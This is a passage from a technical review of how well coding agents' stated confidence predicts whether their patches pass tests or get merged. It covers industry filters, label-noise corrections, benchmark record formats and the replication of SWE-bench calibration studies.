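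Cognition has since published more about Devin, but not merge rates by colour. *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) reports that customers merged 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% a year earlier. Cognition attributes the rise partly to Devin's better understanding of large codebases. Customers also got the confidence ratings during that year, so some of the rise could come from customers skipping red tasks. Skipping them probably can't explain the whole rise. If half the tasks were green and half red, and green ones succeeded twice as often, dropping every red task would raise a merge rate of 34% only to about 45%.

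The rise also affects what the colours mean. Suppose that in both years half the tasks were green and half red, and that green tasks were merged twice as often as red ones. Green would then have meant about a 45% chance of a merge in the first year and 89% in the second, while red would have meant about 45% in the second year. A customer who had learned what green meant in the first year would have underestimated the chance by about half in the second.

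Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) is much more detailed, with 258 sessions from 126 users, but it estimates how many hours of human work a session replaced. It counts a session with pull requests as useful if someone merged at least one. Of the 233 sessions in its evaluation set, 63 had no pull request. Many such sessions are useful, such as those that investigate a bug or review code, but a confidence study that counted only merged changes as successes would label all 63 as failures. Cognition also notes that the merge filter misses defects that people discover later.

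### Google's two filters

*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters for a bug-fixing agent at Google. One declines bugs before the agent starts, and the other hides patches after it finishes. The main evaluation used 174 bugs that people had reported, each with a hidden test. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and attempted each bug 20 times.

The first filter gives a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the bug's title and description but not the code. The model answers "success" or "failure", and the probability it assigns to "success" is the forecast. If the forecast is below 50%, the system declines the bug. The prompt lists five criteria, such as whether the report describes the problem clearly and whether the fix is likely to be small.

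The second filter first discards patches that fail the build or break existing tests, and those where the agent's own last test command failed. A model then reads the bug report and the original version of the files the agent edited, and writes a specification of what a correct fix should do. A second model call compares the patch with this specification and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the bug is fixed. The confidence score is zero if the answer is no, and otherwise an average of the token probabilities in the answer. The system can show every patch that gets a yes, or only the top quarter or tenth by score.

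Together, the filters raised the success rate of a single patch considerably:

| Filters applied | Bugs left | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Decline unlikely bugs | 39 | 21% |
| Also require a yes on the patch | 33 | 29% |
| Also require a score in the top quarter | 25 | 35% |
| Also require a score in the top tenth | 12 | 53% |

The last rate is uncertain because it is based on only 12 bugs. Counting each bug as one trial gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 28% to 77%.

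The filters also block many correct fixes. The agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in its 20 attempts, and the published rates imply that the first filter declined about 30 of these. The second filter would show a given correct patch 54% of the time if the patch only needed a yes, and 16% of the time if it also had to score in the top tenth. Google may accept this because developers' time is scarce, but a company that wanted as many fixes as possible would use looser filters.

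The forecasts were useful for choosing bugs but badly calibrated. Every bug that passed the first filter had a forecast of at least 50%, but a single attempt at these bugs succeeded only 21% of the time, so their forecasts were at least 29 points too high on average. Cambronero and colleagues acknowledge that the raw probabilities may not be calibrated, and argue that this isn't essential if bugs with a better chance of success get higher scores. That is reasonable for Google, which checked the threshold on a separate set of its own bugs, but another company couldn't assume that a forecast of 50% meant an even chance of success.

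The paper shows that adding the guidelines brought the distribution of forecasts much closer to the distribution of actual success rates. But this comparison ignores which forecast belongs to which bug, so shuffling the forecasts among the bugs would give the same result.

For 198 null pointer bugs (crashes from using a missing value), the researchers used people's judgments of the patches to label success. Showing only the top tenth of patches raised the acceptance rate from 38% to 62%. The filter was less useful on data races, where two parts of a program use the same data at once, and did slightly worse than the bug's own reproduction test. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that some patches stop the race by adding a lock that a Google developer would find too crude to accept.

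### Other companies and other labels

A later system at Google shows how much measured calibration depends on the definition of success. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) describes FlowAgent, which suggests fixes when a developer's change fails its tests. Three experienced developers judged 131 of 195 suggestions correct, or 67%. In everyday use, developers previewed fixes for 65,069 changes and applied them to 28,554, or 44%. If FlowAgent had reported 67% confidence for every suggestion, it would have been perfectly calibrated against the experts' judgments but 23 points overconfident if success meant that the developer applied the fix.

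Some of the difference may come from which fixes developers chose to preview. Developers may also leave a correct fix unused, for example because they have already written their own.

At Meta, a language model screened an agent's patches before engineers saw them. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) reports that the agent published nearly 1,600 changes in three months and that engineers accepted 25.5%. The tasks, screening and labels all differ from Google's, so the acceptance rate doesn't show that Meta's agent is worse. The rate is also little evidence of how well the screening worked, since nobody measured how many of the hidden patches engineers would have accepted.

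It can be hard to record even whether a developer used a patch. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes another Meta system, whose users often copied a patch into their editor and then moved or renamed parts of it. The system counted any patch it couldn't trace as discarded.

### Patches that pass tests but wouldn't be merged

The research organisation METR (2026) compared the two success labels directly. It asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They rejected some patches for poor code quality, and others for breaking other code or failing to fix the problem.

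On average, the share of patches that the maintainers would merge was 35 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. If an agent's forecasts of passing were perfectly calibrated, using them as forecasts of merging would therefore overestimate the merge rate by an average of 35 points.

Part of this gap comes from inconsistency in human review. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the agents' merge rates by 68% to allow for this, which reduced the average gap to 24 points. The adjusted gap was 18 points in scikit-learn and 23 in the documentation tool Sphinx.

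Unlike in ordinary reviews, the maintainers had no automatic checks to rely on and the agents could not respond to comments, which probably made the agents look worse. In a company, a developer may merge an agent's pull request after several rounds of corrections. The merge then counts as the agent's success even though it took human help, so it isn't clear whether a confidence report made before the review should count as correct.

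*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes Cognition's benchmark of 150 tasks created by maintainers of 36 open-source repositories, who specified which faults would stop them from merging a patch. One task was to send every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but the patch failed because the maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the function. If the agent had reported 95% confidence that its code worked, it would have been right, but the report would have counted as overconfident when scored against whether the maintainer would merge the patch.

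The announcement reports scores but no confidence ratings. The scores are also out of date, partly because the grading has changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revision that gives a score of zero to runs that used the internet unfairly to find solutions.

### How faulty labels bend the curve

Tests make mistakes in both directions, and the effect on a reliability curve is easy to calculate. Let r be the true success rate in a group of patches, a the share of bad patches that the tests accept, and b the share of good patches that they reject. Then

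observed success rate = r(1 − b) + (1 − r)a

If r is 0.5, a is 0.2 and b is 0.05, the observed rate is 0.475 + 0.1 = 0.575, so an agent that correctly reported 50% would look 7.5 percentage points underconfident.

The same formula applies to merging, with different error rates. If the human patches in METR's study were all good, the maintainers rejected about 32% of good patches. The last column below sets b to that figure and assumes, for illustration, that reviewers accept 10% of bad patches.

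| True success rate | Observed with tests (a = 0.20, b = 0.05) | Observed with review (a = 0.10, b = 0.32) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 16% |
| 50% | 58% | 39% |
| 80% | 80% | 56% |
| 95% | 91% | 65% |

Both labels flatten the calibration curve. Under these tests, a perfectly calibrated agent looks underconfident when it reports confidence below 80% and slightly overconfident above that. Under these reviewers, it looks slightly underconfident below about 24% and overconfident above that, and even flawless patches would count as successes only 68% of the time.

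Someone who knew a and b could recover the true rate:

r = (observed rate − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

For example, if 60% of the patches reported at 95% pass the tests in the table, the true success rate is about 53%.

Audits rarely give a and b directly. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which 7.8% of the patches that passed were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method for finding more wrong patches. The method adds tests for code that the original tests never run, then writes plausible but wrong patches and adds tests that catch them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or 20%.

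That 20% is a share of the passing patches, so it differs from a, the share of bad patches that the tests accept. Suppose 70% of all patches pass, a fifth of these are bad, and the tests reject no good patches. Then 14% of all patches are bad but pass, and the 30% that fail are all bad. The tests therefore accept 14 of every 44 bad patches, and a is about 0.32.

Stronger tests can also reject good patches. Before its main evaluation, SWE-ABS found that its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the official fix, and it revised or removed those tests. If any such tests remained, the 20% figure is too high.

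Estimates of b vary even more. METR had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one of the issues. OpenAI looked only at tasks that its o3 model often failed, and found that 35.5% of them had tests that required particular implementation details. The two findings are compatible because METR's sample was small and OpenAI chose the tasks where such faults were most likely.

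Reviewers also disagree about which tasks are faulty. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, an agent-assisted review flagged 200 tasks as broken, while human annotators flagged 249.

The formula also holds only if a and b are the same at every level of confidence, which may not be true. An agent is probably most confident in a bad patch when the mistake is hard to notice, and hidden tests may miss the same mistakes. Suppose 60% of the patches reported at 95% confidence are good. If the tests accept 20% of the bad ones, 65% of all these patches will pass, but if they accept half, 77% will. The tests would then hide more of the agent's overconfidence at the confidence levels where a team is most likely to skip the review.

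### From one organisation to another

Merging depends on the people involved as well as the code. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests by people and agents and found that the submitter's characteristics had the most influence on whether a project merged a request. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a hand-checked sample in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicated work, and failing builds or tests. If success means a merged change, a correct patch rejected for duplicating someone else's counts as a failure, which the agent could hardly have predicted from the code.

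In many projects, the person who runs the agent also decides whether to merge its work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers 1,105 closed pull requests in which agents tried to make open-source software faster. The person who had run the agent merged 95% of the accepted changes by Cursor, 84% of those by Claude Code and 81% of those by Codex. Projects merged 64% of the changes in small repositories and 44% in large ones.

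The same study suggests that merge rates for one product can vary widely. From January to April 2025, nearly all of these changes came from Devin, and projects merged almost none of them. Cognition's own merge rates for Devin were 34% in 2024 and 67% in 2025. The two sources cover different periods and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but a customer who relied on either could have badly misjudged the merge rate in its own projects.

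Review standards also change. In the open-source projects covered by *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% in 2025 to about 12% in February 2026. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that merge rates rose over time for some kinds of work and fell for others. A correction fitted to merges from mid-2025 could therefore be wrong by early 2026, even if the agent and its tasks stayed the same.

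Overall merge rates are a poor guide to these differences. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), popular open-source projects merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed pull requests by agents, or 61%. A company with the same rate might have stricter reviewers and easier tasks. The base-rate correction can't separate the effects of reviewers and tasks, because it assumes that only the success rate has changed.

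Google's results show that using a model's scores to choose which patches developers see can raise the share of good ones, and Cognition's ratio suggests that Devin's colours give some indication of whether a change will be merged. Neither company has published a reliability curve, and no one has tested whether a rating that works in one company has the same success rate in another.

A new customer can get a rough idea of how often green tasks succeed from the first 10. At least 5 of them will almost certainly end in a merge if the success rate is 80%, but there is only about a 3% chance of this if the rate is 20%. Reliably telling 80% from 70% would take about 150 green tasks.

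## Shared benchmarks and records that would allow comparison

To compare agents' calibration across repositories or companies, researchers need each agent's stated confidence paired with the outcome of the same run. They also need to know which agent, task and question each pair belongs to. The large public records for coding agents contain outcomes but no confidence reports.

### Records of which tasks agents solved

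The AIMS lab at Stanford publishes a table of SWE-bench Verified results for 134 systems on 500 tasks. Each of its 67,000 cells can only be marked correct, incorrect or unobserved. The table is part of AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank*, a collection of 92.1 million scored responses from 270 benchmarks.

The table can still help a calibration study, because it shows how hard each task is. AIMS fits a Rasch model, which comes from educational testing and gives each system an ability θ and each task a difficulty z:

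log-odds of success = θ − z

The Rasch model, fitted to 80% of the cells, predicts the rest with an AUROC of 0.94. Coding agents' own confidence reports have done far worse, but the comparison is unfair to them. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), the systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard solved anywhere from 2 to 396 of the 500 tasks. The model therefore gets many comparisons right from differences in the systems' overall strength alone, which don't help predict which tasks a single agent will fail.

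A fairer test would check whether an agent's confidence reports separate its successes from its failures better than task difficulty does. Even if they don't, the reports could be useful in a company, which wouldn't have results from 134 other systems on the same issue to estimate its difficulty.

SWE-bench's maintainers keep the official leaderboard submissions in a public repository. Each submission on the Verified leaderboard has a verdict for every task and a short file that names the model, but these files are often incomplete. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) covers 107 of these submissions and could not identify the model family for some. For *What's in a Benchmark?*, the researchers searched the web for each entry by name to find out how it worked.

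*Coding Agents Have Converged* had to standardize the model names by hand and infer each harness from the name of the submission. It identified 34 harnesses and 30 models, but only 55 of the 1,020 possible combinations had a submission, and only five had more than one. The leaderboard therefore provides little data for separating the effect of the model from that of the harness.

Someone who has confidence reports but no outcomes could take the outcomes from these records if the reports are forecasts made before a task and the model and harness are the same, because such a forecast applies to any run by that agent. Reports on a finished patch can't be scored this way, since the leaderboard result is for a different patch.

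Data from the calibration studies themselves is more useful. Barkan and colleagues published their code and prompts. Lin and colleagues released their code, their analysis and the step-by-step records of the agent runs in their survey of uncertainty. Researchers would need a common format to combine many such releases.

### Formats with room for confidence

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a shared format for evaluation results and a public collection that had more than 200,000 of them in May 2026. One file describes the whole evaluation, and an optional second file has a row for each task. A row can contain the task's identifier, the agent's messages and tool calls, its score and any error.

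The format has no field for the agent's confidence. Its "uncertainty" fields are for the standard error of a benchmark score. Contributors can't add their own top-level fields, but they could put a confidence report in each row's free-form metadata object.

Labs would have to agree on what to call the confidence number and what it means. If one lab stored 85 under "confidence" and another stored 0.85 under "p_success", a program that combined the two would need to know that both mean an 85% chance of passing the hidden tests.

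People may also leave a new field blank. In the collection, 98% of results don't identify the service that ran the model. The converter for SWE-bench Verified keeps each submission's overall share of solved tasks, which is not enough to plot a reliability curve.

Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, has a more detailed log. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists fields for the task, attempt number, conversation, scores, times and metadata of each run. It lists no field for confidence, but a run can have several named scores, so a developer could store the confidence report as a score next to the test result. If the developer asked the agent for its confidence during the conversation, the answer should already be in the log.

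Inspect can also record who changed a score, when and why. This would help with calibration because audits keep finding faulty verdicts, and correcting one can move a point on the reliability curve.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in a common harness and released the logs of all 21,730 runs. The benchmarks included a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified and a set of competitive programming problems. The leaderboard compares accuracy and cost, but not confidence. The runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each, and asking the agent for its confidence at the end of each run would probably have added little to that.

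### Confidence in a common harness

Rabanser and colleagues did ask that question in the same harness, but on two benchmarks that don't test software engineering. Their study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions for general assistants. An agent may browse the web, read files or write code to find an answer, but is scored only on the answer. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. They ran every task five times.

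After each run, the agent had access to its full conversation and had to reply with a number from 0 to 100. The prompt included instructions to consider any errors the agent had met and any ambiguity in the task. It also described ranges of the scale in words, with 81 to 100 meaning "Very confident, highly certain of correctness". Because the prompt didn't define the number as a probability, a model that answered 85 may have been choosing that phrase rather than estimating an 85% chance of success.

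The study's three measures of what it calls predictability are 1 minus the ECE, AUROC, and 1 minus the Brier score. Only the last counts towards a model's overall reliability score. Rabanser and colleagues intend their measures to be independent of accuracy, but the Brier-based measure depends on it. An agent that always reports its own success rate would get 0.75 if it succeeded half the time and 0.91 if it succeeded 90% of the time, without being able to predict any particular failure.

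Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that success is easier to predict on τ-bench because its agents have fewer possible actions and get feedback from a simulated customer.

Despite the improvements on τ-bench, every model remained severely overconfident. For most models, setting aside the least confident runs raised accuracy no more than setting aside random ones, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The models were better calibrated on GAIA, where Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

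The faulty τ-bench tasks also affected measured calibration. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 clean tasks instead of the full set, predictability improved more than any other aspect of reliability, mainly because calibration improved.

These results don't show how well the same models would judge a patch, but researchers could use the procedure for coding agents with few changes. The harness already runs a version of SWE-bench Verified. Researchers should prompt the agent for the probability that the patch will pass the hidden tests, so that the question matches the label.

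### Reports from the middle of a run

A shared record also has to show when the agent gave each report. Lin and colleagues show that calibrated confidence in each step doesn't guarantee calibration for the whole run.

Suppose an agent takes ten steps, reports 95% confidence in each, and gets each step right in 95% of its runs. Its confidence in the steps is perfectly calibrated. The share of runs without a mistake depends on how the mistakes are spread:

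| How the mistakes fall | Runs with all ten steps right |
|---|---|
| All in the same runs | 95% |
| Independently of each other | 60% |
| Never two in the same run | 50% |

Multiplying the ten confidence reports gives 60%, which is correct only if the mistakes are independent, and they were not in the real runs that Lin and colleagues studied. A run of ten sensible steps can also fail by fixing the wrong bug, and an agent can recover from a bad step and succeed.

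Lin and colleagues propose trajectory-checkpoint ECE (TC-ECE), which measures calibration at several checkpoints along a run. They tested it on runs of up to 50 steps by four models. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling the checkpoints also hid some overconfidence late in the runs.

For example, suppose an agent reports 70% at step 10 in 100 runs, of which 74 succeed. Twenty of those runs are still going at step 40, where the agent again reports 70%, and 10 of them succeed. Pooled across both steps, 84 of the 120 reports come from successful runs, which is exactly 70%. But at step 40, where a team might be deciding whether to stop the run, the agent is 20 points overconfident.

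### Which tasks to use

Candidate task sets differ greatly in how many repositories they cover:

| Task set | Tasks | Repositories | Average tasks per repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public | 731 | 11 | 66 |
| SWE-bench Pro, held-out | 858 | 12 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Pro, commercial | 276 | 18 | 15 |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 3,468 | 6 |
| FrontierCode | 150 | 36 | 4 |

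SWE-bench Pro's public part has enough tasks per repository for a rough reliability curve in each, but its 11 repositories are too few to show much about how calibration would vary across others. SWE-rebench, which an automated pipeline collected from GitHub, has six tasks per repository, far too few for a curve. But it covers thousands of repositories, so it could show how widely calibration varies, which a team with a new repository needs to know. Its labels may contain more errors than those of a hand-checked set.

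#### Repositories and organisations

SWE-bench Pro's commercial part, which uses startups' private code, is the closest of these to ordinary company work. But a patch counts as successful if it passes hidden tests, so the results wouldn't show how often a company would merge the agent's changes.

The number of organisations in a benchmark matters as well as the number of repositories. Each of SWE-bench's 12 repositories is an open-source project with its own maintainers. If an agent were well calibrated on Django and overconfident on SymPy, nobody could tell whether the code or the maintainers' habits were responsible. To distinguish these explanations, a benchmark would need several repositories from each of several organisations, such as four from each of ten companies.

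#### Fresh tasks

SWE-bench Pro keeps its held-out tasks unpublished, which reduces the risk that models have memorized the official fixes, while SWE-rebench's pipeline can continue to collect new tasks.

New tasks make comparisons over time harder. If an agent is better calibrated in June than in January, the agent may have changed or the June tasks may have been easier to judge. Running one older agent on both sets of tasks would help separate these explanations, as long as its developer still offers the same version.

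#### Enough failures

A nearly solved benchmark has too few failures to test whether confidence predicts them. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks on the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, a rate that would leave three failures in 500 tasks.

Suppose an agent's confidence really does have some value, with an AUROC of 0.70. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval would be:

| Successes | Failures | 95% interval for AUROC |
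|---|---|---|
| 497 | 3 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| 350 | 150 | 0.65 to 0.75 |

With three failures, the result would be compatible with both guessing and excellent discrimination, and a single wrong verdict would change the failure count by a third. Calibration would also be hard to test, because an agent that reported 99% every time would look almost perfectly calibrated, and the study would not show how often an agent succeeds when it reports 60%.

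Harder benchmarks, such as ExpertCrowd-SWE, avoid this problem for now. Researchers could also select harder tasks from an older benchmark. They should base the selection on other agents' results, such as the task difficulties in the AIMS table, because choosing tasks that the tested agent failed would make it look overconfident. The resulting curve would apply only to tasks of that difficulty.

### A minimum record

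For results to be comparable, each confidence report needs a small record of its own. Here is an invented one:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Issue 1482, task version 2 |
| Repository | Repo-03, at commit 7c1e09a |
| Organisation | Org-07 |
| Model | Example-Model, version of 14 October 2026, through the developer's own service |
| Harness | In-house harness 3.2, up to 60 tool calls, may run tests |
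| Exact prompt | "What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that your patch will pass all the hidden tests?" |
| Time of asking | After the agent submitted the patch, before the hidden tests ran |
| Raw answer | "About 85%. I couldn't run the integration tests." |
| Confidence used in the analysis | 0.85 |
| How the run ended | Submitted normally after 41 tool calls |
| Success label | Failure |
| How the label was made | Hidden tests, 30 of 31 passed |
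| Attempt | 2 of 3 |
| Date | 12 November 2026 |

The codes for the organisation and repository let researchers group the reports without learning whose software it is. Only the company would keep the list that connects the codes to names. A real commit identifier or issue number could identify a public project, so the company may need to replace those with codes too.

Records need to include the task's version because benchmarks change. The repair of SWE-bench Pro altered instructions and grading files, so a patch for the same task could fail under one version and pass under another. Batzner and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to reproduce published results on a test of matching product listings. They used the same recipe, but the data-processing software had changed and selected different examples, so the two sets of results could not be compared. Their format can store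 a code calculated from a task's content, which would reveal such a change.

A model's name is not enough to identify it. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a service without notice, and that a service that passes requests to several providers may use differently compressed versions under one name. Scores can also depend on the harness, the software that runs the evaluation. Batzner and colleagues cite a model that scored 63.7 with one harness and 48.8 with another on the same knowledge test.

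Older papers often lack these details. The audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gave the original SWE-bench paper a surprisingly low score for disclosure, which it attributes to the paper appearing before most of the harnesses people now use with the benchmark.

Keeping agents' raw answers lets other researchers check how those answers were converted into confidence numbers. When the program that Rabanser and colleagues used couldn't parse an agent's answer, it substituted a number based on how many errors had occurred during the run. That number may be a reasonable prediction, but the agent never stated it, and a researcher with the raw answers could exclude those cases.

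How a run ended determines whether its confidence report belongs in an analysis. In its *Reference Tables*, the software firm nilenso counted how SWE-bench Pro runs ended. A Claude 4.5 model ended 643 runs with a clean submission, but GPT-5 ended only 438 that way. The other runs hit an error or a limit, though some still ended with a submitted patch. Two researchers who treated these runs differently could get quite different calibration curves for GPT-5 from the same files.

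The attempt number shows which reports share a task, so nobody mistakes three attempts at one task for three independent tasks. Every attempt should have a record, including those without a usable confidence report. Otherwise a team could run an agent three times and publish only the attempt that made the agent look best calibrated.

Most of this fits into the existing formats. Inspect already has fields for the task, attempt, model, settings, conversation, score and times. The main additions would be agreed names for the confidence report, when it was requested, the organisation and the labelling method.

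### Sharing counts without sharing code

Even with codes for names, many companies won't release a record for every task. They could share only the number of reports and successes at each confidence level. For example:

| Confidence | Reports | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 |
| 80% | 150 | 90 |
| 95% | 200 | 160 |

These six counts are enough to draw a reliability curve and calculate the overconfidence gap, ECE, Brier score and AUROC. Here the agent is calibrated at 60%, 20 points overconfident at 80% and 15 points overconfident at 95%. If the company reported confidence in ranges such as 90% to 100% instead of exact values, others could only approximate the Brier score and AUROC. The company would still have to describe the model, harness, prompt, timing and definition of success so that others could tell which counts are comparable with these.

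The counts don't show which reports come from the same repository, so outsiders can't tell how uncertain the success rates are. If the 200 reports stating 95% confidence were independent, the 95% interval for their success rate would be about 74% to 85%. If they came from ten repositories with 20 reports each, and results within a repository had a correlation of 0.1, the interval would be about 71% to 89%.

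Separate counts for each repository would solve this, but the numbers would be smaller and easier to connect to particular work. If a repository had one report at 60% and no successes, a former employee might know which change had failed. The company could merge small groups with the neighbouring confidence level. This would be better than deleting them, because low-confidence reports are often rare and deletion might remove them all.

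Outsiders also couldn't correct the labels if the company published only counts. Suppose the company later found that its tests had accepted 20 bad patches. Anyone with the individual records could change those 20 labels and recalculate every score, but without them, outsiders would have to trust the company to do it. Counts would also hide which tasks the company never gave to the agent, although the company could at least publish how many issues it held back at each confidence level.

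Each company could instead analyze its own records and share only the results. Each would fit the same Platt scaling formula and publish the multiplier, the shift and their standard errors, which should account for similarities between tasks from the same repository. Researchers could then estimate how much the corrections vary between companies, much as medical statisticians do with results from different hospitals. They could check how well the formula fitted a company's records only if that company also published its counts. Companies whose agents did badly might not take part, which would make the published corrections look more reassuring than they should.

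## What counts as a replication of a calibration result

If two teams both confirm that a coding agent is overconfident, one may have recalculated a published score while the other ran a new experiment. These confirmations support different claims. A team that repeats a calibration study can do four things:

| Type of repeat | What the team does | What agreement shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Recalculates the scores from the released confidence reports and outcomes | The published numbers follow from the data |
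| Rerun | Runs the same model on the same tasks, with the same harness and prompts | The result wasn't luck in one set of runs |
| Extension | Keeps the design but uses new tasks or repositories | The result isn't peculiar to the original tasks |
| New design | Tests the same claim with its own prompts, harness and timing | The result doesn't depend on one way of asking |

Differences between results get harder to interpret further down the table. If a recomputation gives a different result, someone has made a mistake or left out a detail, such as how to count ties in AUROC. If a new design gives a different result, any of the changes could be responsible.

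The standard terms don't match these four types neatly. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) calls a result reproducible if the same data and code give consistent results, and replicable if studies that collect their own data on the same question agree. Generalizability covers whether a result applies in other contexts. By these definitions, a rerun, an extension and a new design can all be replications.

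The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, defines these terms differently. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), another team reproduces a result if it uses the original authors' materials and replicates it if it uses materials developed independently. A rerun with the published code is therefore a replication for the National Academies but a reproduction for ACM. ACM swapped the two words in 2020, so older papers may use them the other way round. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* uses "repeatability" for a team getting its own result again.

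Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat other teams' studies in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*. They found that their attempts fitted neither the ACM definition of reproducibility nor that of replicability, partly because the commercial models had changed. It's clearer to describe what a team did than to rely on either word.

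### What the two SWE-bench studies agree on

The studies on SWE-bench Verified (December 2025) and SWE-bench Pro (February 2026) differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Barkan and colleagues | Kaddour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 499 from SWE-bench Verified | 100 from SWE-bench Pro |
| Newest models | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 |
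| Forecaster's harness | Inspect | mini-swe-agent |
| Forecaster | The working agent | A second agent that could read code but not run it |
| Forecasts during the work | After every tool call | At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps |

Neither team set out to repeat the other's study, and Kaddour and colleagues describe the earlier one as concurrent work. In the first table's terms, each study is a new design for testing the other's claims.

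Both studies found that agents' average confidence was higher than their success rate, so the main claim held up. The agreement is more convincing because the studies differed in design, which makes it hard to attribute the result to a single prompt, harness or set of tasks.

The general statements in the SWE-bench Pro paper leave out one exception. Three quarters of the way through its runs, Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast was 17%, but it succeeded on 27% of the tasks, so it was underconfident by 10 points at that stage. The replicated claim is therefore that agents are usually overconfident, rather than overconfident at every stage.

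The studies don't replicate each other's figures for the size of the overconfidence. They share no models, and their tasks differ in difficulty, so there is no reason to expect their figures to match.

The two studies also don't settle whether agents judge a finished patch better than they judge a task at the outset. AUROC clearly rose for four of the ten models on SWE-bench Verified, while the small falls on SWE-bench Pro could easily be due to chance. Only the SWE-bench Pro study tried the bug-finding prompt, so the other study doesn't replicate that result.

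### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

The clearest disagreement concerns confidence during the work. On SWE-bench Verified, average confidence rose for every Claude Sonnet model. On SWE-bench Pro, it fell between the 25% and 75% checkpoints for all three models, and then was higher again for the finished patch:

| Model | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
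| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, so chance can't explain the pattern. There are several other possible explanations.

Claude's average forecast was 44 points higher for the finished patch than at the 75% checkpoint. The success rate was 27% throughout, so the last quarter of the work can't have made success that much more likely on average. But Claude read a patch at the end instead of an unfinished record of the work, and it answered a different prompt. It may have given the unfinished runs lower forecasts partly because they weren't finished. If so, the fall in its forecasts came more from reading partial records than from doing the work.

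The researchers asked for confidence in different ways. The prompt for the SWE-bench Pro checkpoints suggested looking for signs of confusion. Barkan and colleagues told the agent that its 70 tool calls were more than it strictly needed, which may have encouraged optimism. Their agent could also see its earlier forecasts and had reason to stay consistent with them.

**How the researchers measured progress.** When a run on SWE-bench Verified ended early, the researchers counted its last forecast at every later step. Suppose every agent reports 70% until its final tool call and then 90%, and the runs end at different times. The average at each step would rise gradually from 70% to 90%, although no single agent's confidence did. Averages taken 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through each run would all be 70%. Someone with the individual forecasts could check for this effect by replotting them against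 the share of each run completed.

**How many runs succeeded.** *Last Step Matters* (2026) compares agents' confidence at the final step with their average over the first 70% of the run. It rose by 15 points in successful runs and fell by 6 in failed ones. If s is the success rate, the average change in points is:

15s − 6(1 − s) = 21s − 6

Average confidence would rise only when more than about 29% of runs succeed. It would rise by about 9 points at a success rate of 70%, but would hardly change at Claude's 27%. Easier tasks could therefore help explain a rise on SWE-bench Verified, but not Claude's fall of 41 points on SWE-bench Pro.

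Opus 4.5 may also behave differently from a Sonnet model. The agents' tools could matter too, because a working agent gets information from a failed test, and a reader may interpret that failure differently.

One experiment could separate most of these causes. A team would run a single model on tasks from both benchmarks and save each run at several points. At each point, it would ask the working agent for a forecast in a copy of the conversation, so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the run, and then give a second agent the same record and question. If the working agent's confidence rose while the second agent's fell, the difference would come from who was forecasting. Both teams have published their code, which should make this easier.

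### How many tasks a repeat needs

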